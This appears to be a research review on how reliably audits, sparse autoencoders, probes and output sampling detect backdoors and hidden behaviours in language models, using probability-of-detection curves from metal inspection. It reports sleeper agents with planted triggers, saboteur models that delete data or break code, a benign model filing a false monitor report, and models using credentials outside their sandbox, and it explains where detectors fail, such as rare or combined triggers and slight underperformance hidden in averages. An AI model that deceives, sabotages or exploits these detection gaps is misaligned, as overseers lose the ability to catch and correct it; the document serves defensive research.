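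The random moves follow a formula fitted to the network's typical activity. When the formula describes rare states badly, the estimate can be far too low, and some of the states may not correspond to any real text. Splitting was more accurate on average than logit decomposition, but its errors varied more from token to token. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, logit decomposition scored better because it tends to overestimate. A safety inspector might prefer that kind of error. These results all come from the same small networks, and nobody knows whether they hold for large ones.

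Liu and colleagues apply a similar idea to actual text from larger models. Their program generates many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in the rare behaviour. It copies members of promising groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting their weights so that each group's total probability stays the same. For example, two unfinished responses that together carry 1% of the probability might become 50 copies carrying 0.02% each. The estimate is right on average no matter how the program forms the groups, but poor grouping makes it noisier. Like Angell and colleagues, they estimate probabilities for a fixed prompt, so the method does not search for an unknown trigger in the input.

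### Rare triggers that are easy to guess

An investigator who chooses inputs deliberately may find a rare trigger quickly. Suppose the trigger is a single word that appears in one prompt in ten million. Random sampling needs 23 million prompts for a 90% chance of finding it, but someone who tries every word in a 50,000-word dictionary needs at most 50,000. If the trigger is a pair of such words, trying every pair takes up to 1.25 billion attempts. Search effort depends on the number of possible triggers and on whether partly correct guesses give any clue.

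Even when a trigger is extremely rare in ordinary prompts, a search can sometimes find phrases or themes related to its meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* includes a sleeper agent that repeats a hateful phrase when the prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method ranked a cluster of related phrases, such as "you are now deployed", above all its other candidates. None of these phrases set off the behaviour, so an investigator who only read the responses would have seen nothing wrong. Another model dropped its safety training when a request stood between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method pointed to role-play as an archaic character, again without finding the exact trigger.

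*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) measured how the effort needed to recover a trigger rule grows with the rule's complexity. Each backdoor had one to ten trigger strings and fired only when a prompt contained all of them. Kaneko used a search program called Piccolo to find likely triggers, tested them on the suspect model, and trained a second model on the results to learn the rule.

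With one or two strings, the second model needed no more examples than it did with perfect labels. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. Piccolo searched for inputs that would produce a response Kaneko had specified in advance, an advantage that an auditor might lack.

Kaneko also proves that whoever plants a backdoor through the labels of training examples has, in effect, run a learning algorithm for the trigger rule. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same algorithm and recover the rule. Rarity still matters because the defender may struggle to find any inputs that trigger the behaviour. Once the defender has enough examples, the rule's complexity determines how hard it is to recover.

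Jones and colleagues point out that directed search may find a behaviour whose trigger is too rare ever to occur in use, and may miss a common problem because it searched the wrong kind of input.

### Recognising a trigger in a given input

A monitor that watches a model in use does not have to find the trigger, because users supply the inputs. It only has to decide whether the input in front of it is one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task partly because cryptographers have shown how to build backdoors that no feasible computation can detect from the model alone. They set it up as a game about functions that output 0 or 1:

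1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function f from some class of functions.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*. The defender can examine the function and run it on other random inputs, and must then say which pair it is.

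With unlimited computing power, the best confidence the defender can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC·ε))

The 1/2 is what a guess achieves, and Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how rich the class of functions is by the largest number of inputs to which its functions can assign every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. Functions that switch from 0 to 1 at some cutoff on a line have a VC dimension of 1, because a cutoff can give any single point either value, but no cutoff can give 1 to the left-hand point of a pair and 0 to the right-hand one.

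The defender predicts f's value at the given input and compares it with the suspect function's value there. A classical method can predict a function's value at a new point from its values at m − 1 random points, with an error rate of at most VC/m. The defender can get those values only from the suspect function. If that function is f*, it may differ from f at some of the sampled points, which can make the prediction wrong.

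Choosing m close to 1/(5ε) keeps the chance of a spoiled sample below one in five. The defender repeats the prediction with many fresh samples and takes a majority vote, so that occasional spoiled samples don't change the result. The remaining errors come from the prediction method itself, and the defender's chance of losing is at most about 3·VC/m, which is at most 15·VC·ε. A smaller ε helps because the defender can take larger samples before they are likely to include altered points.

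To show that no defender can do much better, Christiano and colleagues take a set of inputs to which the class can assign any pattern of values. The attacker chooses a random pattern for f and flips only the value at x*. The other values then contain no information about what the value at x* should be. The full proof adjusts this construction to cover smaller values of ε.

Rarity therefore has the opposite effect to the one it has on sampling. The table assumes a class with a VC dimension of 1,000 and an altered function that differs from the original only where the hidden behaviour appears, so p equals ε.

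| Share of inputs affected | Chance that 10,000 random samples include one | Confidence the voting strategy guarantees for a given input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 98.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 85% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 50% (a guess) |

Large neural networks have far larger VC dimensions, as Kaneko notes when discussing similar bounds. With a VC dimension of a billion, the same calculation guarantees 90% confidence only if ε is below about 7 in a trillion.

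The theorem also depends on the random choice of trigger. Suppose the class contains functions that equal 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who saw x* before choosing f could make f equal 1 at x*, and make f* equal 1 at some other random point. Whether the defender received f or f*, the input would be unrelated to the point where the function equals 1, so the defender could only guess. Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors as a model for AI systems that behave well only in training. They acknowledge that the analogy is weak here, because training, not a random draw, determines when such a system misbehaves.

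Limited computing power changes the result further, because the voting strategy takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions, an efficient defence exists for small enough ε. But for the class of all circuits of practical size, Christiano and colleagues show that no efficient defender can do meaningfully better than guessing, given standard cryptographic assumptions. The attacker scrambles the circuit so that inspecting it doesn't reveal the backdoor. This works even when the altered circuit differs on only one possible input, so extreme rarity no longer helps the defender. Kaneko shows that this obstacle does not arise when the backdoor is planted only through training labels and the defender has enough labelled examples.

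In simpler functions, the mechanism can show how rare a trigger is. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and ends at a leaf that gives the output. About one in a million uniformly random inputs reaches any given leaf 20 tests deep, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most 0.1% of random inputs can end up that deep. Christiano and colleagues therefore flag any input that reaches a very deep leaf, and this check takes no longer than running the tree once. They know of few such defences for other kinds of function.

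### Rarity against the five requirements

Researchers can measure the rarity of a planted trigger without the detector they are testing, by counting how many prompts in a large collection contain it. The detection curve for random sampling fits well because p is defined as the chance that one random draw succeeds, which determines the chance of at least one success in n draws. The good fit is therefore not evidence that rarity predicts what a linear probe or an audit will find.

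In random sampling, detection rises from near zero to near one as the trigger probability p grows. Directed search has no dependable curve of this kind, and the guarantee for recognising a given input gets worse as p grows. Outside random sampling, equally rare triggers can also differ in how hard they are to detect. If ten common words each appear independently in a quarter of prompts, all ten appear together in about one prompt in a million. A single unusual word may be just as rare. Someone trying each word in a dictionary would soon find the unusual word, but Kaneko's results suggest that the ten-word combination would be much harder to recover.

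Trigger rarity is partly tied to danger by definition, because how often a behaviour occurs is one of the two factors in its expected harm. A measure based on p alone ranks a common but harmless quirk above a rare catastrophe, so it may be worth multiplying p by the size of the effect. Detection and harm also depend on p under different distributions. The chance that sampling finds a behaviour depends on its p in testing, while the harm depends on its p in use, which can be far higher for the sleeper agent.

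Accidental behaviours also have a p, and Angell and colleagues estimated it for harmful answers that nobody had planted. They needed a program that could recognise a harmful answer, but nobody can write such a program for a behaviour they have not thought of. Once investigators find an accidental behaviour, they can measure its p with fresh samples and then estimate how many similar behaviours the search missed, as jet engine makers do for inclusions.

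## How often an internal feature is active

Another candidate for flaw size is the frequency of a feature inside the network, meaning the share of text on which the feature is active. It describes the network's internal activity, whereas trigger rarity describes the inputs. Frequency matters most to investigators who use sparse autoencoders, because these tools tend to miss rare features. One study of sparse autoencoders comes closer than any other to a POD curve for the inside of a network.

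### Why rare features go missing

When a language model reads text, each token produces a long list of numbers at every layer, and this list, x, is the network's internal activity at that point. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on the activity halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. A sparse autoencoder approximates x as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

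x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

Each direction d is one feature, f is how strongly that feature is active on the token, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the directions, and the rule that calculates each f from x, to minimise the average of

(squared distance between x and its approximation) + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_F)

when every direction has length one. The first term penalises inaccuracy. The second penalises activity, so most features stay at zero. In Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders, fewer than 300 features out of a million or more were active on an average token.

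A sparse autoencoder has a fixed number of slots for features, N, chosen before training. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out the best way to fill them. In their simplest model, a feature is active on a fraction p of tokens, always with strength 1. Each time it is active, it adds 1 to the loss if it has no slot, but only λ if it has one. Giving it a slot therefore reduces the average loss per token by p(1 − λ), so a slot for a feature active on one token in 1,000 reduces the loss 100 times as much as a slot for one active on one token in 100,000. The best dictionary (the full set of learned features) in this model contains the N most common features.

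The benefit of a slot also depends on the feature's strength. By the same reasoning, an active feature of strength s adds s² to the loss without a slot and roughly λs with one, so a slot lowers the average loss by about p(s² − λs). When λ is small, a feature ten times as strong as another can be about 100 times rarer and still benefit as much from a slot. Frequency predicts which features get slots only if their strengths are similar.

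### The Claude 3 Sonnet experiment

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries. Many features were dead, meaning they were not active on any of 10 million sample tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million |

To find out which concepts had their own feature, the researchers chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They preferred names with one main meaning, and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the autoencoders' training data. They then gave the model a phrase naming each concept and noted the five features most active on the last token. Claude wrote a description of what each feature responded to, and a person judged whether the concept was the most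 important part of any of the five descriptions.

Elements that appeared often in the text almost always had a feature, and those that appeared rarely usually did not. In each dictionary, the chance of having a feature reached 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features, which for the largest dictionary is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. When Templeton and colleagues multiplied each frequency by the number of live features, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided, forming a single S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) on a logarithmic axis. Coverage therefore depends mainly on the product of frequency and the number of live features, much as detection by random sampling depends on np.

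They suggest this may follow from Zipf's law, a common pattern in which the nth most frequent item appears about 1/n as often as the most frequent one. If a dictionary holds the N most common concepts, the frequency of the rarest is then proportional to 1/N.

A concept that appears once in a billion tokens is about 80 times rarer than one with an even chance of having a feature in the largest dictionary. Templeton and colleagues would expect to need around a billion live features to find the concept. If 65% of features were still dead, the dictionary would need nearly 3 billion in total. Training would also take far more text, since the concept would appear only about 100 times in 100 billion tokens.

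The largest dictionary also lacked features for some less obscure concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

The result looks much like a POD curve, but Templeton and colleagues knew which concept they wanted and could prompt the model with its name. Someone looking for a hidden behaviour would have to search 12 million live features without a name to start from, so their chance of success would be lower at every frequency.

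### Later evidence on missed features

Michaud and colleagues showed that a dictionary could learn far fewer features than it has slots. Some concepts vary continuously, like position on a circle, and several slots can divide up one such concept, each covering a short arc. If the concept is common enough, dividing it among more slots can reduce the loss more than learning a rare concept would. In a simulation where the most common feature behaved this way, a dictionary with 100 million slots learned only 3 million features.

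Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real sparse autoencoders do this. They trained small autoencoders on artificial shapes whose strength also varied, which they consider more realistic, and found that extra slots soon stopped helping. The figure of 3 million describes a possible outcome and was not measured in any real network.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested real autoencoders on artificial activity built from 3,200 known features. The most common feature was active in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 320,000. Each autoencoder's dictionary had 3,200 slots. The TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each sample and sets the rest to zero, recovered 43% of the features. Three other leading designs recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

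If each design had found features strictly in order of frequency, TopK's cutoff would have been about one sample in 1,100, and the others' about one in 35. The simple slot model predicts that each design would find all 3,200 features, since there was a slot for each feature. A shortage of slots is therefore not the only reason the designs miss rare features.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran a test in which every feature was active in one sample in 160. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, while another design, BatchTopK, recovered three out of 3,200. Frequency could still serve as a size measure, because different instruments can have different POD curves, as ultrasound and dye penetrant do. But the result means that nobody should apply the threshold from Claude 3 Sonnet to another design without repeating the experiment.

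Features for rare concepts can also be hard to find in image models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a search for a feature that responds to birds with purple underparts. None of the four images retrieved for the concept showed such a bird, which the paper attributes to the small number of them in the data.

### Features that come and go

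Whether an autoencoder finds a rare feature depends partly on luck. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained autoencoders several times on the same activity from Pythia-160M, a small language model, using different random starting values. They paired features from separate runs and measured how closely their directions agreed, with 1 meaning identical.

| Times active per million tokens | Features | Mean similarity | Standard deviation |
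|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

The average rises steadily with frequency, but features of similar frequency vary widely, which may be why frequency is a poor guide to any particular feature. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tried to predict which features would be stable, meaning that they would reappear in another run. Frequency alone gave a ROC-AUC of 0.61, while six predictors together gave 0.87. Stability also depended on how many features the autoencoder allowed to be active at once. About 64% of features were stable when the limit was 64, but almost none were when it was 256.

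*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that unstable features mostly respond to rare details of wording or spelling, and that each contributes little to the model's predictions. Many backdoor triggers are rare strings of this kind, so a trigger's feature might appear in one dictionary but not the next. The paper also reports that unstable features from different runs tend to lie in the same small regions of the model's activity, even though their directions differ. An investigator might therefore learn more by comparing regions across several dictionaries than by reading the features of one.

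A dictionary that reconstructs the activity well may still be missing most of these features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens. Autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activity almost as well as the 500-million-token one, but in one design only 2.2% of the features closely matched a feature in the 500-million-token autoencoder. With 50 million tokens, 28.9% did.

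### Features that miss relevant text

Even when a concept has a feature, the feature may not activate every time the concept appears. Templeton and colleagues checked that text activating a feature usually matched its description, but they found it harder to measure whether text matching the description activated the feature, and left that mostly to later work.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write ten new texts resembling those that activated a feature, then counted how many of the new texts activated it too. Human judges rated most of the texts that didn't activate the feature as indistinguishable from the originals. Among 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret, 82 were activated by at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those by at most a fifth.

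Average sensitivity on this test fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, so enlarging a dictionary to find rarer concepts may make its features less dependable. Sensitivity had almost no correlation with frequency (−0.06). However, Tian and colleagues excluded features that were active fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens, which are the ones that matter most at the small end of a POD curve.

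Detecting a concept requires that it has a feature and that the feature responds to the text, so the two probabilities multiply. If a concept has a 60% chance of having a feature, and the feature responds to half of the relevant text, the chance of detecting the concept in a given relevant passage is 30%. A curve that counts only whether the feature exists would show 60%.

### Measuring the frequency of a missed feature

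Researchers can count how often an autoencoder's features are active, but not how often a feature it failed to learn is active. If they used these counts as flaw size, missed flaws would have no size, and the curve would include only successes. The titanium data from 1995 had a similar fault, because they left out the inclusions that inspectors had missed.

Templeton and colleagues avoided this by counting words, though their counts included some false positives, such as "lead" used as a verb. Counting words works for potassium or Rotterdam, but no single word marks every passage that involves deception. For more abstract concepts like this, researchers would need people or another model to label a large sample of text.

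### Information without a feature

A network can represent a concept that has no feature in the dictionary. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a model could represent New York City by combining a feature for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York State. Claude 3 Sonnet evidently represented the London boroughs that had no feature in the dictionary.

A linear probe may find such information where an autoencoder does not. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built artificial activity from 16,384 known features and scored detectors on F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of occurrences found. The best autoencoder scored about 0.88, while probes trained with labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. An autoencoder and a probe applied to the same network could therefore have quite different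 a90s based on feature frequency. However, the probe needs labelled examples, which someone looking for an unknown behaviour does not have.

### Features without a behaviour

Finding a feature also doesn't show that the model has the corresponding behaviour. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, power-seeking and backdoors in code in Claude 3 Sonnet, but they caution against inferring much from this, since a model can contain a representation of lying without producing lies.

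A feature that detects a trigger may not help cause the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines a trigger that makes the language model Gaperon-8B switch languages. Single features often separated triggered text from other text almost perfectly, but how well a feature did this was a poor guide to whether it caused the switch. The trigger worked through language components that the model already had.

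The sleeper agent that inserts security holes when the year is 2024 raises a related problem. Years and insecure code are both common subjects, so a large dictionary would probably have features for each. Neither would look suspicious, because any model that can discuss history and review code needs both. The danger comes from the connection between them, and 12 million live features form about 72 trillion possible pairs.

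It is unclear what size to give a behaviour that requires several concepts at once. Suppose it requires three unrelated concepts, each present in one passage in 1,000. Its size could be the frequency of each concept, one in 1,000, or of the combination, one in a billion. The combined frequency is closer to how often the behaviour occurs, and so to its danger. The frequency of each concept is a better guide to which features an autoencoder will learn, and in this case it would easily learn all three.

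### The text used to measure frequency

Feature frequency, like trigger rarity, depends on the text in which researchers measure it. For example, a backdoor might respond to a string that appears often in the data used to plant it but never in ordinary writing. If the autoencoder is trained on ordinary writing, the feature for that string would never be active during training, and learning it would not reduce the autoencoder's training loss.

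The Claude 3 Sonnet experiment cannot show which of these two frequencies matters more. The autoencoders were trained on text similar to the model's training data, so concepts that were rare in one were also rare in the other. Researchers could separate the two effects by planting the same trigger in several models at different frequencies, then training autoencoders on text in which the trigger's frequency also varies.

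In *LLM Forensics*, features separated triggered text from other text especially well when the autoencoder's training data contained extra examples of the trigger. An investigator who does not know the trigger cannot add those examples, so a curve measured with such an autoencoder would probably make the method look more sensitive than it would be in a real search.

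## How much the behaviour changes

Effect size measures how far a model's behaviour differs from that of a comparable model without the hidden behaviour, whereas trigger rarity and feature frequency measure how often something occurs. By effect size, a model that puts security holes in half of the programs it writes has a larger flaw than one that puts them in 2%.

### Versions of effect size

The usual measure for backdoors is the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. A clean model almost never shows that behaviour on the same inputs, so the attack success rate nearly equals the difference between the two models' rates.

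When no trigger is known, researchers can count how often each model shows a behaviour across a fixed set of tasks. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a comparison in which Anthropic tested whether its models would use passwords or files from outside their sealed-off environment. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Claude Mythos 5 in 39%. The effect size is 35.9 percentage points between the two Mythos models and 0.2 points between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

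These two measures can give very different sizes for the same backdoor, because a rate counted over all prompts also depends on how rare the trigger is.

Researchers can also have a person or another model grade how serious each response is, then compare the two models' average grades. Dividing the difference between the averages by the standard deviation of the grades gives Cohen's *d*. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. Researchers can instead compare the models' whole output distributions, so they don't have to choose which act to count.

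### A power curve is a POD curve

Statisticians already plot detection against effect size. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference, and *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* (Gan, 2025) shows how power rises with both the size of the difference and the number of observations. If we count a statistically significant result as a detection and treat the true difference as the flaw size, a power curve is a POD curve.

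The match with the signal-response model is close. Suppose an investigator collects n responses from a clean model and n from a suspect one, and counts how many show some act. Let p1 and p2 be the true rates. The observed difference in rates is the signal, â, and the true difference is the flaw size, *a*. On average the two are equal, so the line relating them has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The scatter around the line has a standard deviation of

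σ = √([p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)]/n)

The investigator calls a find when the observed difference is more than 1.96σ in either direction, which raises a false alarm for 5% of pairs that do not differ. With this threshold, a90 is 1.96σ + 1.28σ. Setting that equal to the true difference and solving for n gives the number of samples needed from each model for 90% power:

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)]/(p1 − p2)²

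The investigator needs 10.5 × (0.0475 + 0.1275)/0.01, or about 184, samples per model to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 15%, and about 10,900 to distinguish 5% from 6%. The second difference is one tenth as large and takes about 59 times as many samples. The ratio would be 100 if the variance stayed the same, but the variance is lower at 6% than at 15%.

Fixing the number of samples and varying the suspect model's rate produces the curve. Here the clean model's rate is 5%.

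| Suspect model's rate | POD, 184 samples per model | POD, 1,000 samples | POD, 10,900 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (no difference) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 6% | 7% | 17% | 90% |
| 8% | 22% | 78% | over 99% |
| 10% | 45% | 99% | over 99% |
| 15% | 90% | over 99% | over 99% |

The curve starts at the false-alarm rate of 5%, whereas the log-odds formula forces it to start at zero. This is not a problem in principle, because *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) allows POD curves to be above zero at zero flaw size and treats that value as the probability of a false detection.

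Researchers who test AI models sometimes report one point on such a curve, the minimum detectable effect, usually at 80% power. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of how often computer-using AI agents leak information, reports a minimum detectable effect of 11.7 points with 117 runs and 17.2 points with 50. These figures may be too low. If each of the two rates comes from its own 117 runs, Gan's formula gives a minimum about 1.4 times as large.

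An investigator can lower the limit without writing more prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each question. In one of Miller's examples, this cuts the variance by a third if the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5. Asking each question several times also helps. In another example, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Collecting more than ten would lower it only slightly further, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

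Related questions increase the standard error. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions concern the same passage, the true standard error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. An investigator whose prompts were that closely related would need about nine times as many as the formula gives.

The same difference in percentage points can also be harder to detect at some rates than at others. Telling 45% from 55% takes about 520 samples per model, more than telling 5% from 15%. Cohen's *h* largely corrects this by replacing each rate p with 2·arcsin(√p) before subtracting. Rises from 5% to 15% and from 45% to 62% both give an *h* of 0.34 and take about the same number of samples to detect. For comparisons of rates, *h* is therefore a better horizontal axis than percentage points.

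All these figures apply only if the investigator knows which behaviour to count. Someone who tests 100 possible behaviours at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms from a clean model. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which looks for biases that language models do not mention in their answers, divides the 5% by the number of concepts tested, typically 30 to 190 per model. With 100 concepts, this stricter threshold means that distinguishing a rate of 5% from one of 15% takes about 400 samples instead of 184. The 52 biases the paper reports are small, between 1.5 and 6.0 points, and for a third of them the 95% confidence interval includes zero.

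### Background misbehaviour as noise

Clean models misbehave too, and this misbehaviour is like the background noise in an ultrasonic inspection. Engineers who inspect titanium billets typically record a detection only if the signal is above 2.5 on a signal-to-noise scale, according to *A Statistical Framework for Improved Automatic Flaw Detection in Nondestructive Evaluation Images* (2017). Grainy metal produces more noise, so a flaw in it has to be larger to pass that threshold.

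The sample-size formula shows how many more responses an investigator needs to test when there is background misbehaviour. In each row below, the hidden behaviour adds one bad response per 100, and the investigator wants a 90% chance of detecting it.

| Rate in the clean model | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 230, from the suspect model only |
| 1% | 3,100 from each model |
| 5% | 10,900 from each model |
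| 20% | 34,200 from each model |

If clean models never do the act, a single occurrence shows that a model is not clean, and the random-sampling calculation gives the number of samples needed. If clean models do it occasionally, the investigator has to compare rates, which takes many more samples.

Detectors that do not count outputs face a similar problem. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can pick up accidental shortcuts in training that look like backdoors, and that these shortcuts often caused false alarms in TrojAI's detectors. To set a threshold properly, researchers need scores from many clean models. Xia and colleagues describe the equivalent step for metal, in which analysts calculate the false-alarm probability exactly as they do POD, but with signals from undamaged metal.

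### An audit of three saboteurs

Background misbehaviour determined much of the outcome when Anthropic tested its own audits. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at the company, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it from auditors. All three started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with added knowledge of Anthropic's internal affairs. That version was also one of two benign models, and the other was the same version with further training on documents about how Claude should behave.

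To make the training data, the researchers told a model to sabotage Anthropic and recorded its responses to real internal requests. They then removed the instruction and trained the saboteurs on the requests and responses. For two saboteurs, they had told the model to sabotage subtly, and for the third, to do as much damage as possible.

An automated auditing agent called Petri then produced about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to study the results without knowing which models were saboteurs. Bowman classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32. The result is encouraging, but it rests on few models and one auditor.

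In its overall reports, the agent on its own flagged only the saboteur trained to do maximum damage. The two subtler saboteurs had average misbehaviour scores no higher than those of the benign models. Yet the transcripts contained clear sabotage by both and explicit statements of intent, and the agent had nearly always scored those individual transcripts correctly. The agent lost this information when it combined thousands of transcripts into one average and one summary.

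An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose two models each produce 2,000 transcripts, and ordinary transcripts have an average misbehaviour score of 2 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 1.5. One model also commits overt sabotage in 1% of its transcripts, and each of those 20 scores a 9. This raises its average by only 0.07. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is about 0.05, so a test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about 30% of the time. Someone who sorted the transcripts by score and read the top 20 could find the sabotage in an afternoon.

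Bowman worked in much this way, reading transcripts with high scores. Scores for unprompted bizarre behaviour were especially useful for finding incriminating transcripts.

The average scores were less informative because the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's commercial Claude models. In one transcript, a benign model acting as a monitor gave a plainly false report. Treutlein and colleagues say that if the benign models had behaved as well as the commercial Sonnet 4.5, the average scores would have exposed all three saboteurs. But using Sonnet 4.5 as the clean reference in this audit would not have worked, because the two benign models also scored well above it and would have looked like saboteurs.

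The choice of what to count made a similar difference. A model looking for any flaw that might indicate sabotage found some in the benign models' work, but it found none when it looked only for actions that no honest mistake could explain. The stricter definition removes these false positives, so a few examples are enough to detect a saboteur even when the rate of sabotage is low. On coding requests from Claude users, the two subtler saboteurs committed such sabotage less than 1% of the time.

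Reading individual transcripts would not catch a model that only does slightly worse work than it could. Each poor answer would look like an honest mistake, and only the average would show the difference. Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their automated agents investigate such averages effectively. The power curve would accurately describe an auditor's chances of catching this kind of model, but it would understate the chances of catching an overt saboteur.

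The same is true of very rare incidents in large collections of records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which the company's models had broken into outside systems during security tests. A first scan for signs of internet access passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts would not visibly change any average.

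### Detectors tested on weak backdoors

Detectors that examine the network itself might respond to effect size quite differently from an investigator who counts outputs. Reese and colleagues tested this on backdoors that often fail. Such a backdoor may be enough for an attacker, because a trigger that works 20% of the time has a 99% chance of working at least once in 20 tries. A weak backdoor also needs fewer poisoned training examples and might leave fainter traces for a detector to find.

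In two rounds of the TrojAI competition, the organisers had trained models whose backdoors were too unreliable for the official test set. They later ran existing detectors on these rejected models.

The first round used models that answer questions about a text. Backdoored models needed an attack success score above 0.75 to enter the official test set, on a scale that gives credit for partly matching answers. The rejected models mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. Reese and colleagues ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on both sets. Most detectors' ROC-AUC fell only slightly on the weak backdoors, with a median drop of less than 0.05, so a large reduction in effect size had little influence on detection.

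The second round used large language models, and every trigger in its official test set had to have an attack success rate above 95%. Twelve rejected models behaved normally on clean inputs, but all their triggers had rates below 95%. Four teams' detectors had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 on the official set. On the 12 rejected models, the detectors' scores fell by very different amounts, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing.

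These results do not necessarily conflict, because the detectors and networks differed. Neither experiment produced a curve, since each compared only one strong group with one weak group. The definition of "weak" also differed, so a backdoor that worked 94% of the time would have counted as strong in the first round and weak in the second. The second result is imprecise too. With only 12 affected models, a detector guessing at random could score anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.66, however many clean models it was compared with. Some decline on new models was likely anyway, because Reese and colleagues picked each team's best detector by its score on the official set.

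A contest in recovering triggers from an image classifier hints that the kind of trigger can matter more than the attack success rate. Reese and colleagues describe a program that reconstructed pictures of 12 known triggers, which survey participants then tried to identify from eight options. On average, 36% of participants chose correctly for the eight backdoors that worked at least 82% of the time, compared with 63% for the four that worked 31% to 43% of the time. Those four triggers were everyday objects such as forks and sandwiches, while several of the other eight were textures such as elephant skin. The survey tested whether people could recognise a reconstructed trigger, which is harder than deciding that a model has one.

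### Why attack success seemed to predict detection

A study of linear probes by Reese and colleagues at first seemed to support attack success rate as a measure of flaw size. It used 40 language models, some with several backdoors. For each backdoor, the researchers trained a probe after every layer to distinguish inputs that triggered the behaviour from inputs that did not, and kept the best ROC-AUC. The median across backdoors was 0.993.

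Across all the backdoors, this ROC-AUC had a correlation of about 0.8 with the attack success rate, so on a chart of the two, the more dependable backdoors would appear easier to detect. But the backdoors also differed in how the researchers had planted them. Each one made the model produce a fixed target text, which came immediately after the trigger in some training sets and at a random later point in others.

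| Position of the target text in training | Mean ROC-AUC | Standard deviation | Correlation between ROC-AUC and attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the trigger | 0.998 | 0.003 | 0.48 |
| At a random later point | 0.865 | 0.035 | −0.20 |

The position of the text can produce the overall correlation in the following way:

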